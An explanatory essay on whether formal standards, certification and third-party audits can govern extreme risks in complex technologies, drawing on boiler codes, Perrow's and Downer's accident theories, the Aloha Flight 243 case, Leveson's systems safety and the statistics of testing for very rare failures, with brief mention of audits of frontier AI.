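# Whether formal standards and third-party compliance can govern extreme risks in complex technologies

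## What standards and third-party checks are, and what makes a risk extreme

A standard is a written, agreed specification of what a product, process or organisation must be or do. In third-party compliance, a body independent of both maker and buyer checks that someone has met a standard, a law or a stated policy. Industrial countries rely on both to keep boilers, toys, airliners and nuclear reactors safe, and governments and companies have begun to apply them to advanced artificial intelligence. The method has a long record with products that fail often enough for people to learn from the failures, but scholars disagree much more about its record with technologies whose worst failures are very rare and very large.

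### A pressure vessel, from rule to stamp

Even a simple product like a steel tank for compressed air passes through every stage. US states and Canadian provinces have laws on boilers and pressure vessels, and workshops build to a code from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a non-profit body. Volunteers from all parts of the pressure-equipment industry write and maintain that code, according to *The National Board & ASME Guide* (2026). This manual comes from the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, whose members are the chief inspectors of those states and provinces.

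A workshop needs a certificate from ASME before it may build to ASME's boiler and pressure vessel code. To get one, it must sign an agreement with an inspection agency, write a manual on how it controls quality, and show a visiting team that it works that way. ASME has offered these certificates since 1916, and more than 6,800 holders now have them, according to its *Boiler and Pressure Vessel Certification*. The certificate covers the company's quality system, and ASME expressly declines to approve or endorse any individual tank.

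*Building your first ASME code vessel, start to finish* (2013), an article in the trade magazine The Fabricator, follows one air tank through a newly certified shop. The shop's estimator consults the inspector before quoting a price, and the shop pays for half a day of the inspector's time. The inspector sets the "hold points", stages at which work must stop until the inspector has looked at it, and the number of hold points partly determines the bill. Engineers calculate the wall thickness, and the inspector checks their calculations. The inspector returns to check how the parts fit before welding, and again to examine the welds and watch the pressure test and stamping. The inspector and the company's quality representative then sign a report on the tank.

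The maker runs the test and the outsider watches it. For steam boilers, an older edition of the code published by the Wisconsin Legislature requires the maker to fill the boiler with water, raise the pressure to at least one and a half times the maximum working pressure, and then lower it for a close examination of the metal. If no rule covers a part and nobody can calculate its strength with reasonable accuracy, the maker must build and test a full-size sample.

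The inspector works for a state, a city, a province or an insurance company licensed to write boiler insurance. The shop pays the agency's fees but cannot apply the ASME mark unless the inspector agrees. The National Board also lists free access to every part of the plant where code work is under way, the right to add inspections, and the right to make a welder requalify if there is specific reason for doubt. Phrases like "acceptable to the Inspector" recur throughout the list, so much depends on the inspector's judgement. An insurer that covers boilers loses money when they burst, which probably offsets some of the conflict of interest created by the shop paying the fees.

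### Three kinds of rule

Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, use a water pipe to explain the difference between prescriptive and performance rules. A prescriptive rule, which they call a design standard, specifies what to build, such as a copper pipe of a given gauge and diameter. The manufacturer may not use stainless steel instead, however well it works. A performance rule specifies the result, so the manufacturer may use any material as long as the pipe withstands a stated pressure in a stated test. Carnahan and Phelps prefer performance rules where possible because they leave room for new designs.

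A management rule specifies a process that a company must run. Cary Coglianese, a US scholar of regulation, gives the sample wording "establish and execute a safety management program". US rules for large chemical plants require each plant to analyse its own hazards, choose its own remedies, write its own emergency procedures and audit itself. ASME's requirement for a quality manual is a smaller example of a management rule. The tank code as a whole mixes all three kinds of rule, since it also lists permitted materials and requires a pressure test.

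*Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, examines why a regulator might let a company choose its own precautions, with pipelines and offshore drilling as its cases. The committee explained that catastrophic risks can arise from combinations of conditions peculiar to one company or site, which a regulator writing detailed rules will not know about. But when a rule leaves the precautions to the company, it is harder to tell whether the rule works. Such a rule, known as a management rule, does not require a company to show that major accidents have become less likely. It rests on the presumption that steady attention to risk will make them so, and the committee conceded that data may never prove it. People often call these rules "performance-based" because they are flexible, but the committee thought this was a mistake,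 because they don't require any particular performance.

Regulators can also simply require companies to avoid harm and penalise those that fail. This works as a backstop, but it is a poor main defence against a disaster that would cause several times more damage than the company could pay for, or kill the people it had a duty not to harm.

### Who checks, and what a certificate covers

In product checks, the maker is the first party, the buyer is the second, and a third party is independent of both. A supplier's declaration is the maker's own statement that its product meets a standard. Carnahan and Phelps consider it suitable where a fault would do little harm, where penalties exist, or where authorities can pull a bad product from the market. Certification is a formal statement by a reviewer, usually a third party, that a product, process or organisation meets a standard. It matters which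 of these the reviewer assessed, because a certificate under ISO 9001, a widely used standard for quality management, covers how a company runs itself and does not certify any particular product it sells.

Accreditation is a check on certifiers by a higher body. This chain of checks ends with the accreditation bodies, which declare their own compliance with the international standard for accreditors, though their peers in other countries may assess them too.

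Under delegated certification, a regulator lets a manufacturer's own staff carry out part of the official review, which blurs the line between maker and checker. A mild version exists for boilers, where an employee trained and certified by the manufacturer may do the inspector's work on some mass-produced items, and the outside agency usually audits the arrangement once a year. The best-known case is aviation. *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005), a US government notice in the Federal Register, traced delegation to whole companies back to the 1950s, when the aircraft industry was expanding rapidly and the government's aviation agency had limited resources for certifying small aeroplanes, engines and propellers. The agency also wanted to use manufacturers' knowledge of their own products. Today the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets authorised companies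 perform functions that they would otherwise ask the agency to perform, as it explains in *Delegated Organizations*. In 2018 Congress required a dedicated office to oversee these companies, and the FAA opened one the next year. As a technology gets more complicated, both reasons for delegating get stronger, and so does the concern that manufacturers are checking their own work.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is safe enough for a given use. The developer or operator has to make this argument, whereas a certifier checks a system against a list of clauses. The UK Ministry of Defence uses a similar definition for military systems and wants the case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid", which leaves a lot to the reader's judgment. Accident inquiries have found some safety cases seriously deficient.

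All of these checks can be done honestly and competently and still miss the danger. Carnahan and Phelps imagine a standard for coffee pots that covers the electrical safety of the cord but omits the heating element. A pot could pass every test in it and still give its owner a shock. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between compliance and adequacy reviews. A compliance review assesses whether a company followed the rules, in this case its own published safety policy, while an adequacy review assesses whether those rules, and the way the company carries them out, are enough to contain the risk. The tank inspector reviews compliance by checking whether a vessel meets the code. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects its inspectors to assess adequacy as well, and gives them guidance on judging whether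 a safety case is adequate. An entirely accurate audit can therefore still mislead the public, and Homewood and colleagues list a false sense of security among the hazards of the reviews they recommend.

### What makes a risk extreme

Ordinary product safety depends on feedback from failures. Thousands of shops build pressure vessels, and when some leak or burst, the people who write the safety code can revise it. The international definition of a standard that Carnahan and Phelps quote comes with a note that standards should rest on "the consolidated results of science, technology and experience", and for most products there is plenty of experience. Regulators can also recover from mistakes. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission requires independent tests of children's products, and it has penalties and a recall system for unsafe ones that get through.

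An extreme risk is a risk of harm so large or irreversible that society cannot learn to control it by letting it happen repeatedly. After a dam fails above a city, for example, it is too late for a remedy such as a recall. Because failures are few, regulators can learn little from them. A long period without a failure is also weak evidence that a rule works, since the same thing can happen under a useless rule. The National Academies committee accepted that rules against catastrophes are inherently difficult to assess for this reason. It suggested that regulators and companies collect data on near misses and other warning signs. These data should help, but the committee warned that they may not track the risk of a major accident closely enough to be the basis for an enforceable target.

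The harm also falls on people outside the contract. A coffee-pot buyer can choose to pay more for a pot with a safety mark, but people who live below a dam are at risk without having bought or signed anything. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) similarly describes advanced AI as a possible source of severe costs to "unconsenting third parties". If maker and customer bear only part of the loss, neither has reason to pay for as much checking as the outsiders would want.

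Stein and colleagues compared nine audit regimes in high-risk US industries and found that public bodies were more involved in auditing where risks were uncertain and the potential harm to outsiders was high, and also where the information was sensitive or the checking expensive. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in designing the audits, collecting the evidence and judging it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government assesses those auditors. These nine cases, which the researchers scored themselves, are enough to suggest a pattern in who audits, but the study did not measure whether public auditors prevent more accidents.

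### Three questions, and the main positions

Much of the doubt about standards comes from science and technology studies (STS), which examines how people produce and use scientific and technical knowledge. Its researchers, many of them trained as sociologists or historians, spend time in laboratories and design offices, interview engineers and read archives to learn what made a test count as good, or how an inspector decided that a crack did not matter. They commonly argue that applying a rule takes a decision the rule does not contain, and that people bring shared habits and assumptions to that decision. The claim that engineering facts are inventions is less common, and this kind of research need not imply it. The sociologist Barry Turner took a related view of disasters in the 1970s. As Denyer and Pilbeam summarise it in *Learning from failures in complex systems*, laws and codes of practice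 embody a culture's accepted beliefs about hazards, and people have to rethink those beliefs after a disaster.

The question of whether standards and outside checks can govern extreme risks breaks down into three smaller questions. A certificate is good evidence of safety only if the answer to all three is yes.

A rule can come close to stating what safety requires for an air tank, because rule-writers have a century of code-writing to draw on. This is harder for a complex technology, a system whose many parts, including people and organisations, interact in ways its designers cannot fully list. Rule-writers may not know what to require, or they may rely on something that every competent engineer believes but that turns out to be false. The sociologist John Downer calls the disasters that result from such false beliefs epistemic accidents.

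Systems differ in how well anyone can verify, before use, that they meet the rule. A boiler can largely be checked by filling it with water at one and a half times its working pressure. In doubtful cases, the code calls for testing a full-size sample, which the builder of a large dam or a nuclear power station can seldom do.

A third-party checker needs the access, the incentive and the power to report a failure. The tank inspector can go anywhere in the plant and can withhold the stamp, but the incentive to report a failure is less certain. In other cases, all three may be in doubt. In the least demanding AI compliance review that Homewood and colleagues describe, the company announces that a review took place and delays nothing, whatever the reviewer found.

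Supporters of extending audit regimes know about these difficulties and think good design can handle most of them. Homewood and colleagues argue that reviews make companies more likely to keep their own commitments, partly because staff may tell an outsider things they have not told their managers. Stein and colleagues want government bodies to run the most safety-critical tests of advanced AI, which might require hundreds of staff in a large jurisdiction. They would leave more routine audits to private firms under public oversight.

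Others accept rules and audits but worry about relying on them too heavily. Denyer and Pilbeam questioned two panels totalling 30 British safety experts and concluded that organisations need both specific rules and broad principles, because specific rules are easier to put in place but can encourage a box-ticking attitude. This conclusion rests on expert opinion rather than accident counts. Many STS scholars go further, arguing that formal rules depend throughout on experience and judgement that nobody can fully write down, though they do not usually conclude that society should scrap the rules.

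A few writers think some technologies should not be built at all. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that society should abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power because their inevitable risks outweigh any reasonable benefit. He feared disasters that come from small faults combining in ways no inspector's checklist covers, so better inspectors would not have changed his mind.

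## The philosophical argument: rules and tests do not interpret themselves

The STS view of rules comes from philosophy, and its best-known illustration is in Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who learns to continue a series by adding two. The pupil does this correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil claims to be going on in the same way as before. The earlier numbers fit "add two" and "add two up to 1000, then four" equally well, so they cannot show which rule the teacher meant. The teacher can explain what "the same way" means, but the pupil might misunderstand the explanation too.

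In the 1970s David Bloor, one of the founders of the sociology of scientific knowledge, built on arguments like this. The result was finitism, the view that past uses of a rule or concept never fully determine how it applies to the next case. People still agree about most cases, and finitists attribute this to shared training and habit. The sociologist Harry Collins described a related circular problem in laboratories, called the experimenter's regress. Researchers judge a new instrument by whether it gives the right result, but if nobody knows the right result yet, they need a working instrument to find it.

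*Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer 2010) applied these ideas to engineering, and *On Ignorance and Apocalypse* (Downer 2019) explains the part about testing more clearly. The argument below combines the two papers.

1. A standard is a finite text, and the people who apply it have seen a finite number of past cases.
2. Every new case resembles the old ones in some ways and differs in others. The text cannot list every difference that matters, and a second text on how to read the first would have the same gap.
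3. People therefore have to decide what the standard means in the new case. This is interpretive judgement. They usually agree at once, because they trained in the same way.
4. A test is evidence about a product in use only if it resembles real use in every respect that matters. Testers can control a limited number of conditions, but there is no limit to the number that might matter. This is the problem of relevance.
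5. Testers choose which conditions to reproduce by relying on what they already believe about the product. Its designers usually hold the same beliefs, so the test can repeat a mistake in the design.
6. So no standard fixes its own application, and no test certifies its own relevance. A product can meet every rule, pass every test and still fail for a reason that nobody had good grounds to suspect.

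One of Downer's examples of the problem of relevance is a soil bacterium that a German company modified in the 1990s to turn crop waste into alcohol. By his account, the US Environmental Protection Agency first tested it in sterile soil, following assumptions that suited chemicals better than living things. When researchers in Oregon put the bacterium into living soil, the wheat growing there died within two weeks. Environmental campaigners turned this into a story of a narrowly avoided global famine. The lead researcher later withdrew a claim that the agency had approved field trials, and conceded that her fears went beyond what she had observed. The example still supports the narrower point that a test in sterile soil will miss any harm that depends on what lives in the soil, however often the agency repeats the test.

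For safety, the steps about evidence matter more than the steps about meaning. Trained inspectors read most clauses the same way, and when they don't, somebody can rewrite the clause. A false belief about which conditions matter is harder to correct because nobody knows it is there. Downer accepts that there is a truth about how a machine will behave, which becomes obvious when the machine fails. But he argues that no procedure can infallibly separate true engineering beliefs from false ones beforehand.

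### Three accounts of disaster

Barry Turner found that people had failed to act on warnings before the disasters he studied, and he called disasters "failures of foresight". If he is right, somebody could in principle have acted in time, and rules and audits can help by making people report warnings and respond to them. Turner knew that this is often very difficult in practice. Many later researchers share his premise, including Diane Vaughan, who studied how organisations come to accept warning signs as normal.

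Charles Perrow thought that some disasters come without any recognisable warning. His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. As Downer retells it, moisture leaked from a blocked water filter and tripped the valves that controlled the flow of cold water into the cooling system. Backup valves should have taken over, but they were closed, and a tag hanging from a switch covered the control room light that would have revealed this. Then a relief valve stuck in the wrong position while its light showed the right one. The operators could not work out the state of the reactor in time, and part of the core melted.

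Each of these faults was ordinary. All large plants run with some stuck valves and obscured lights, so a rule that forbade them would close every plant. This coincidence was extremely unlikely, but a reactor has so many interacting parts that there are billions of opportunities for some coincidence to occur. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they are inevitable, not because they are common. Downer points out that engineers could have prevented this one with a near-perfect valve costing ten million dollars, but they could not have built every part to that standard.

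Perrow used two properties, complexity and coupling, to predict where normal accidents would happen. Complexity, in his sense, depends on how many parts interact and on whether people can see and expect the interactions. He called an assembly line linear rather than complex because its parts affect each other in a familiar sequence. A tightly coupled system has little slack, so one event leads to the next quickly and automatically, and people have little time to step in. An assembly line is tightly coupled, since one stoppage halts the whole line. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because the collapse of its sociology department would not immediately affect the physicists.

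Perrow thought nuclear plants and large aircraft were complex and tightly coupled. Standards for components do little to prevent normal accidents in such systems, because these accidents can happen even when each component fails no more often than its standard allows. Designers can simplify a system or give it more slack, but in Perrow's theory the only complete protection is not to build it.

A single false belief about one part can cause an epistemic accident if people had good reasons to hold it, even in a system that is not complex or tightly coupled. Perrow would have called this a component failure and blamed an institution for careless testing or inspection. Downer replies that perfect diligence would not help if the testers and inspectors shared the designers' mistake. He expects epistemic accidents to be more common with new designs and materials, where engineers have less experience.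 Shared mistakes are a particular problem for third-party compliance, since a reviewer can be financially independent of a company and still have learned engineering from the same textbooks as its engineers.

### Aloha Airlines Flight 243

Downer's main case is an accident on 28 April 1988, when about 18 feet of the cabin roof tore off a Boeing 737 flying at 24,000 feet between two Hawaiian islands. The decompression swept a flight attendant overboard to their death, and eight other people suffered serious injuries. The pilots landed on Maui with 94 people still aboard.

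Boeing had designed the skin of the aircraft so that any tear would stay small. Strips called tear straps divided it into panels about ten inches square. When a crack reached a strap, it would change direction and open a flap of skin, letting the air escape without endangering the rest of the structure. The design allowed for a crack of up to 40 inches. Boeing's engineers thought the worst damage would come from a broken engine blade, so they tested the design by driving two 15-inch blades through a pressurised section of fuselage. The holes were shorter than 40 inches, and the skin flapped open as predicted.

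They also knew about fatigue, the slow cracking of metal under repeated stress. An aircraft's skin stretches a little every time the cabin fills with pressurised air, usually once per flight. The industry believed these cracks grew slowly enough for routine inspections to find one long before it reached 40 inches. Boeing pressurised half a fuselage section 150,000 times, twice the number in its design life, and no major cracks appeared, but the Aloha aircraft's fuselage failed after 89,680 cycles.

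*Boeing 737-200*, the FAA's later account of the accident, explains that the aircraft differed in how its skin was joined. On early 737s, one sheet of skin overlapped the next by about three inches at each joint. Three rows of rivets ran along the joint, but Boeing intended the glue between the sheets to carry the load. The glue had to stay at the temperature of dry ice until shortly before use. If it gathered condensation or set too early, parts of the joint bonded poorly or not at all. Moisture then got in, corroded the metal and forced the sheets further apart, leaving the rivets to carry the load. Each rivet hole had a knife edge that concentrated the stress, and small cracks grew from many neighbouring holes.

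Each of these cracks was hard to detect, and because they lay along a single row of rivets, they could suddenly join into one crack longer than 40 inches. Engineers call this multiple-site damage. The tear straps did not stop the crack, perhaps partly because some of them had also come unglued. Boeing's test section did not develop multiple-site damage, probably because its glue was good and it had never flown through Hawaii's salt air.

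The inspection rules also relied on the belief that the skin would flap open safely. Older aircraft had to undergo extra structural inspections, but these left out the thin fuselage skin on the grounds that damage to it would be obvious. In 1987, after airlines had found cracks, Boeing advised them to inspect all the overlapping joints. The FAA made this compulsory for only one joint on each side of the aircraft. An FAA employee later testified that the agency had chosen the joint most likely to crack, according to its statistics, and had considered how much work the inspections would involve. The Aloha roof gave way at a different joint, which an airline could have left uninspected while fully complying with the order.

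The 1987 order also shows Wittgenstein's problem on a small scale. It told airlines to repair cracks according to Boeing's instructions, which called for a patch and new protruding-head rivets along the rest of the joint's upper row. Airlines took the new rivets to be part of the patch, but FAA staff said they had meant the whole joint. Aloha patched its cracks and did not replace the other rivets. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, criticised the order as inexact in its *Safety Recommendation* (1989) to the FAA. Later orders were more explicit, which shows that the FAA could fix this ambiguity once it knew about it.

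### The investigators' case against the airline

Downer concludes that nobody could have foreseen or prevented the accident, but the investigators disagreed. The NTSB's case summary, *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711*, gives the probable cause as the failure of Aloha's maintenance programme to detect the damage. It also criticises Aloha's management and the FAA, and notes that Boeing had never produced a complete remedy for the faulty joints.

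There had been many warnings. Airlines first reported corrosion in these joints in 1970, and Boeing stopped using the glued design in 1972. In 1974 it told airlines to look for fatigue cracks there, before anyone had found one in service. In 1981 a Taiwanese 737 that had also spent much of its life on short island flights broke up in mid-air, killing all 110 people aboard. Flight Safety Australia's *Aloha 243* describes this as a precursor, although the FAA attributes it to corrosion in the lower fuselage. Aloha reported cracking in 1984, and it had found a 7.5-inch crack in another of its 737s, along the same joint that later failed. In October 1987 Boeing's continuing fatigue tests produced multiple-site cracks in a rear section of fuselage, which counts against Downer's claim that the aircraft performed as calculated in every test.

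Aloha inspected its aircraft too rarely for the number of pressurisation cycles they went through, which matters much more for fatigue than flight hours. Boeing recommended a major inspection every 20,000 flight hours, and Aloha did one every 15,000. But Aloha's flights were so short, about 24 minutes on average for this aircraft, that its fleet went through cycles at about twice the rate Boeing had assumed. Under a schedule the FAA had approved, Aloha's aircraft therefore went through one and a half times as many cycles between inspections as Boeing's recommendation allowed for.

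Aloha also split the major inspection into 52 packages spread over eight years, so nobody assessed the whole aircraft at once. The inspector who found cracks in one joint had received only two hours of formal training in crack detection. Another inspector could not explain what signs of corrosion to look for. After the accident, investigators found bulging skin, popped rivets or similar damage on almost every 737 in the fleet. Aloha may not even have complied with the 1987 order. The joint it did inspect contained cracks that the required electrical test should have revealed, and investigators could not establish whether the airline had done the test badly or skipped it.

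An FAA team had visited Aloha in December 1987, four months before the accident, and had looked chiefly at manuals and records. Boeing had done its own review a month earlier, at Aloha's request. It started with the aircraft and found them in poor condition, but discussed the findings only with Aloha, and the FAA's local inspector did not see them. The FAA team did notice that Aloha had no effective internal audit, but apparently thought the regulation on this was too subjective to enforce. According to the NTSB, the FAA's formal position was that an airline that complied with the regulations was "safe".

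Downer answers most of this in a footnote. He says that maintenance always looks messier up close than in its official description, that Aloha insisted it had met the FAA's requirements, and that it seems to have faced few sanctions. He also argues that warnings look clear only in hindsight. This may excuse the passenger who noticed a crack in the fuselage while boarding and told nobody, but it is harder to excuse Aloha, which had already found a long crack in the same place on another aircraft.

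Turner's and Downer's accounts both seem partly right about Aloha. Tests and years of service supported the belief that the skin would flap open, and according to the FAA's account, the industry knew about the cracks without fully understanding their implications. But good maintenance would probably have found the corrosion and cracks in time, even if nobody had corrected the belief. Aloha therefore supports Downer's claim that inspection rules can repeat a designer's mistake, but not his claim that the accident was unavoidable.

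Downer has since accepted that any particular example of an epistemic accident is open to dispute. He suggests the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident as another example, but concedes in a note that it may not qualify if the operator should have kept up with newer earthquake research. He says logic alone shows that epistemic accidents must exist, because some accidents result from false beliefs and even well-founded beliefs are uncertain. This does not strictly follow, because the false beliefs that cause accidents might all be badly founded, although that would be surprising.

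### What people can learn from each kind

Downer compares normal and epistemic accidents in detail, because the differences affect what a regulator can do after a disaster.

| | Normal accident | Epistemic accident |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Small faults that combine by chance | A well-founded belief that is false |
| Foreseeable? | No, because there are too many possible combinations | No, because the belief looks like any other sound belief |
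| More likely in | Complex, tightly coupled systems | Highly innovative systems |
| Will the same accident happen again? | Almost certainly not | Probably, until someone finds the mistake |
| What investigators learn | Little that is new about the parts | That a theory or test was wrong, and how to correct it |

The de Havilland Comet, an early British jet airliner, shows why recurrence matters. Investigators could not work out why one broke up over the sea in January 1954. According to Downer, a second was lost to the same cause less than four months later, and investigators recovered the wreckage and discovered that the metal was cracking at the corners of the square windows only after this second loss. Airliners have had rounded windows since then.

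Once people understand an epistemic accident, they can write its lessons into a rule. After Aloha, the FAA made corrosion control programmes compulsory and required manufacturers to show through full-scale tests that widespread fatigue damage would not occur within an aircraft's design life. But a new rule can have the same weakness as the old one. The NTSB recommended testing every new jet design to at least two lifetimes, as Boeing had done with the 737 section. The board knew that Boeing's test had missed the problem, probably because the glue in the test section was good. It therefore also asked manufacturers to identify the parts prone to multiple-site damage, which they could do only because of what Aloha had taught them.

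Downer probably underestimates what normal accidents can teach. The exact sequence at Three Mile Island may never happen again, but an obscured warning light could contribute to many different sequences, and operators can easily move the tag that covers it. His point about epistemic accidents is more troubling for extreme risks. Engineers learned about metal fatigue from accidents that each killed at most a planeload of people, and learning about an extreme risk in the same way could kill far more.

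### Accidents in which every part works

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, agrees with Perrow that interactions cause disasters but is more hopeful about controlling them. *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004) describes an accident at a chemical plant in England where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and the flow of cooling water. Its programmers had been told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were. When a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox, the computer followed these instructions. But catalyst had just entered the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water. The water flow stayed low, the reactor overheated, and its contents escaped into the air through a relief valve.

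Every part had worked as specified, so an inspector checking each one against its specification would have passed them all. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) describes the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in similar terms. The lander's legs produced some false signals as they unfolded, which was normal. The software treated these as signs of landing, as its specification required, and shut down the engines too early.

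Leveson therefore distinguishes reliability from safety. Reliability is the probability that a part will do what its specification requires. Safety is a property of the whole system, so asking whether a valve is safe is meaningless without knowing what it is connected to. In her method, engineers begin with conditions that the system must never violate, for example that the power is off whenever the access door is open. They then work out which managers, regulators or machines enforce each condition, what information each of these needs, and how its model of the system could become wrong. An accident means that one of these controls was missing or did not work.

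An important part of the Aloha accident was that the airline and Boeing knew more about the state of the aircraft than the FAA inspector who could have demanded changes. He also oversaw nine other operators and seven repair stations, and he had not seen Boeing's report on the aircraft.

If Leveson is right, certifying each component does not make a system safe, and some standards have to cover interactions between parts and between organisations. She thinks engineers can often design out dangerous interactions. In her view, air traffic control is safe because its designers kept it loosely coupled, with separate sectors and enough space between aircraft for controllers to correct a mistake. She and her colleagues have applied her method to the management of the space shuttle, US missile defence and outpatient surgery, which is evidence that it can be used on real systems but not that it prevents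 accidents.

Leveson's method also faces the problem of relevance. An analyst in 1987 who believed that torn aircraft skin would flap open harmlessly would have seen no need for a control to stop the roof coming off. Leveson makes a similar point in her history of the steam engine. High-pressure boilers exploded frequently in the first half of the nineteenth century, and adding safety devices did not help because engineers did not fully understand what happened inside a boiler. Accident rates fell only after engineers gained that understanding.

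### What the critics leave standing

Leveson and colleagues doubt that Perrow's theory fits the record. Perrow placed aircraft and nuclear weapons among the complex, tightly coupled systems, yet commercial aircraft have very few accidents and no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. He rated manufacturing and mining as less prone to normal accidents, but refineries, chemical plants and mines have had many accidents of other kinds. Leveson and colleagues argue that risk depends on the particular design, so rating a whole industry makes little sense. Perrow admitted in a footnote that he might have judged some industries' complexity from their accident records, which would make the theory circular. The nuclear weapons example is weaker than it looks because there have been many near misses, which Leveson and colleagues accept could be read as evidence of either luck or good defences.

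Andrew Hopkins, another critic of Perrow, complains that normal accident theory explains few real disasters and gives little help in preventing them. Perrow had already conceded much of the first point, since he did not count the Challenger space shuttle, the Bhopal gas leak or Chernobyl as normal accidents. Downer replies that a category can be small and still be real, and that it is useful to know that some accidents are not preventable. Hopkins's objection is still strong against anyone who uses Perrow to dismiss regulation, because if most disasters have more ordinary causes, better rules and management could prevent most of them. But it does not help a regulator deciding whether to allow a technology that could destroy a city, where even a rare kind of accident matters.

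Downer (2017), in *The Aviation Paradox*, reports and tries to answer a more general complaint about STS from two historians of technology. Walter Vincenti argued that engineers care more about utility than truth, so puzzles about perfect knowledge rarely get in their way. Edward Constant observed that "most of our stuff works most of the time". Downer agrees that philosophical doubts have not stopped engineers from building pocket supercomputers. But he answers that safety claims about reactors are different, because anyone who says a meltdown will practically never happen is claiming to be almost certain. A small doubt about a test matters little for a phone, but for a reactor it can easily be larger than the risk the regulator wants to rule out, as the arithmetic of rare failures also suggests.

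This is a good answer, but it narrows the argument considerably. The problem of relevance applies to every test, including the water test on a boiler, and nobody thinks boiler tests are worthless. Philosophy can establish that any test might mislead, but how often tests do mislead is a factual question, and probably depends on how new the technology is and how much experience engineers have with similar designs.

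The argument shows that rules, tests and certificates cannot make anyone nearly certain, in advance, that a new and complex technology will not fail disastrously. It does not show that rules are useless, and Downer doesn't say that they are. He thinks people can greatly reduce the number of accidents, and he attributes the safety of airliners to decades of experience with very similar designs. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, he blamed a simple and preventable error in manufacturing or maintenance for the panel that blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX in January 2024. Rules, tests and certificates can still deal with known dangers such as corroded joints and untrained inspectors, and that would probably have been enough at Aloha.

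## The statistical argument: why very rare failures cannot be ruled out by testing

Even if tests matched real use perfectly, showing that a system almost never fails would take an enormous amount of testing. The best-known target comes from civil aviation, where a critical system should fail catastrophically less than once in a billion flying hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) pointed out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this target is reasonable. If 1,000 aircraft flew for 30 years with a system that only just met it, the chance of at least one catastrophic failure would still be about one in ten, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

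### How long a test must run

Suppose that a system fails at a constant average rate of r per hour, and that each hour of running is independent of the others. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is then e^(−rT). A tester who has seen T clean hours wants to conclude that the true rate is below r, which is reasonable only if a system as bad as r would probably have failed by then. Let a be the doubt the tester will accept, meaning the probability that a system with rate r gets through the test by luck. Then

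e^(−rT) = a, and so T = ln(1/a) / r.

For 95% confidence, a is 0.05 and ln(1/a) is about 3, so the system has to run without failure for about three times the average interval between failures that the tester wants to claim. To claim one failure in a billion hours, a single unit would have to run for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years. For 99% confidence, it would have to run for 4.6 billion hours. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reprints a table with the same figures from IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems. If the system fails during the test, or if anyone changes it, the count normally starts again.

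Testing can support more modest claims. A reactor's emergency shutdown system acts only when something else goes wrong, so engineers count its failures per demand rather than per hour. According to *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000), 99% confidence in a failure rate no worse than one in 1,000 requires about 4,600 demands without a failure, and one in 10,000 requires about 46,000. Engineers ran a test of the larger size on the protection software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station.

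*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, applies this reasoning to computers that control aircraft and reactors. The paper explains that software has a failure rate because its inputs come from the outside world, and nobody knows when one will trigger a hidden flaw. This is true even though a program does not wear out and always does the same thing in exactly the same circumstances. If each input has a small chance p of causing a failure and the program handles K inputs an hour, the chance of a failure within t hours is 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt). This is very close to 1 − e^(−Ktp), the same curve as before with r equal to Kp.

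They then calculated how long testers would wait, on average, to see one failure at the required rate of one per billion ten-hour flights, or one per ten billion hours.

| Copies on test | Expected wait for the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies. A good estimate of the failure rate would also require more than one failure, so a proper test would take even longer.

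### Why fixing bugs does not close the gap

Testers usually fix each bug as it appears, so the program improves during testing. Statistical models can extrapolate this improvement, so perhaps a tester could predict a very low failure rate without waiting to observe it.

Butler and Finelli tried this on data from six experimental programs. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its first bug was removed and on less than 0.1% after its sixth. They extended the trend to the failure rate required of a flight control system that handles ten inputs a second. To reach that rate, testers would have to remove 23 bugs, and the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the other five programs, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These figures rest on the generous assumption that the trend continues far beyond the data.

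Bugs differ enormously in how often they cause failures, and testing finds the most frequent ones first, so reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. In a study of large IBM systems that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults would each have caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. In their figures for a military-style command and control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

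A repair can also introduce a new bug, and there is no limit to how bad it might be. For nuclear protection systems, whose targets are fairly modest, Littlewood thinks this is probably a more serious objection than the waiting time. The cautious course is to treat the repaired program as a new one and count only the time it has run without failure since the last fix.

### Backups that fail together

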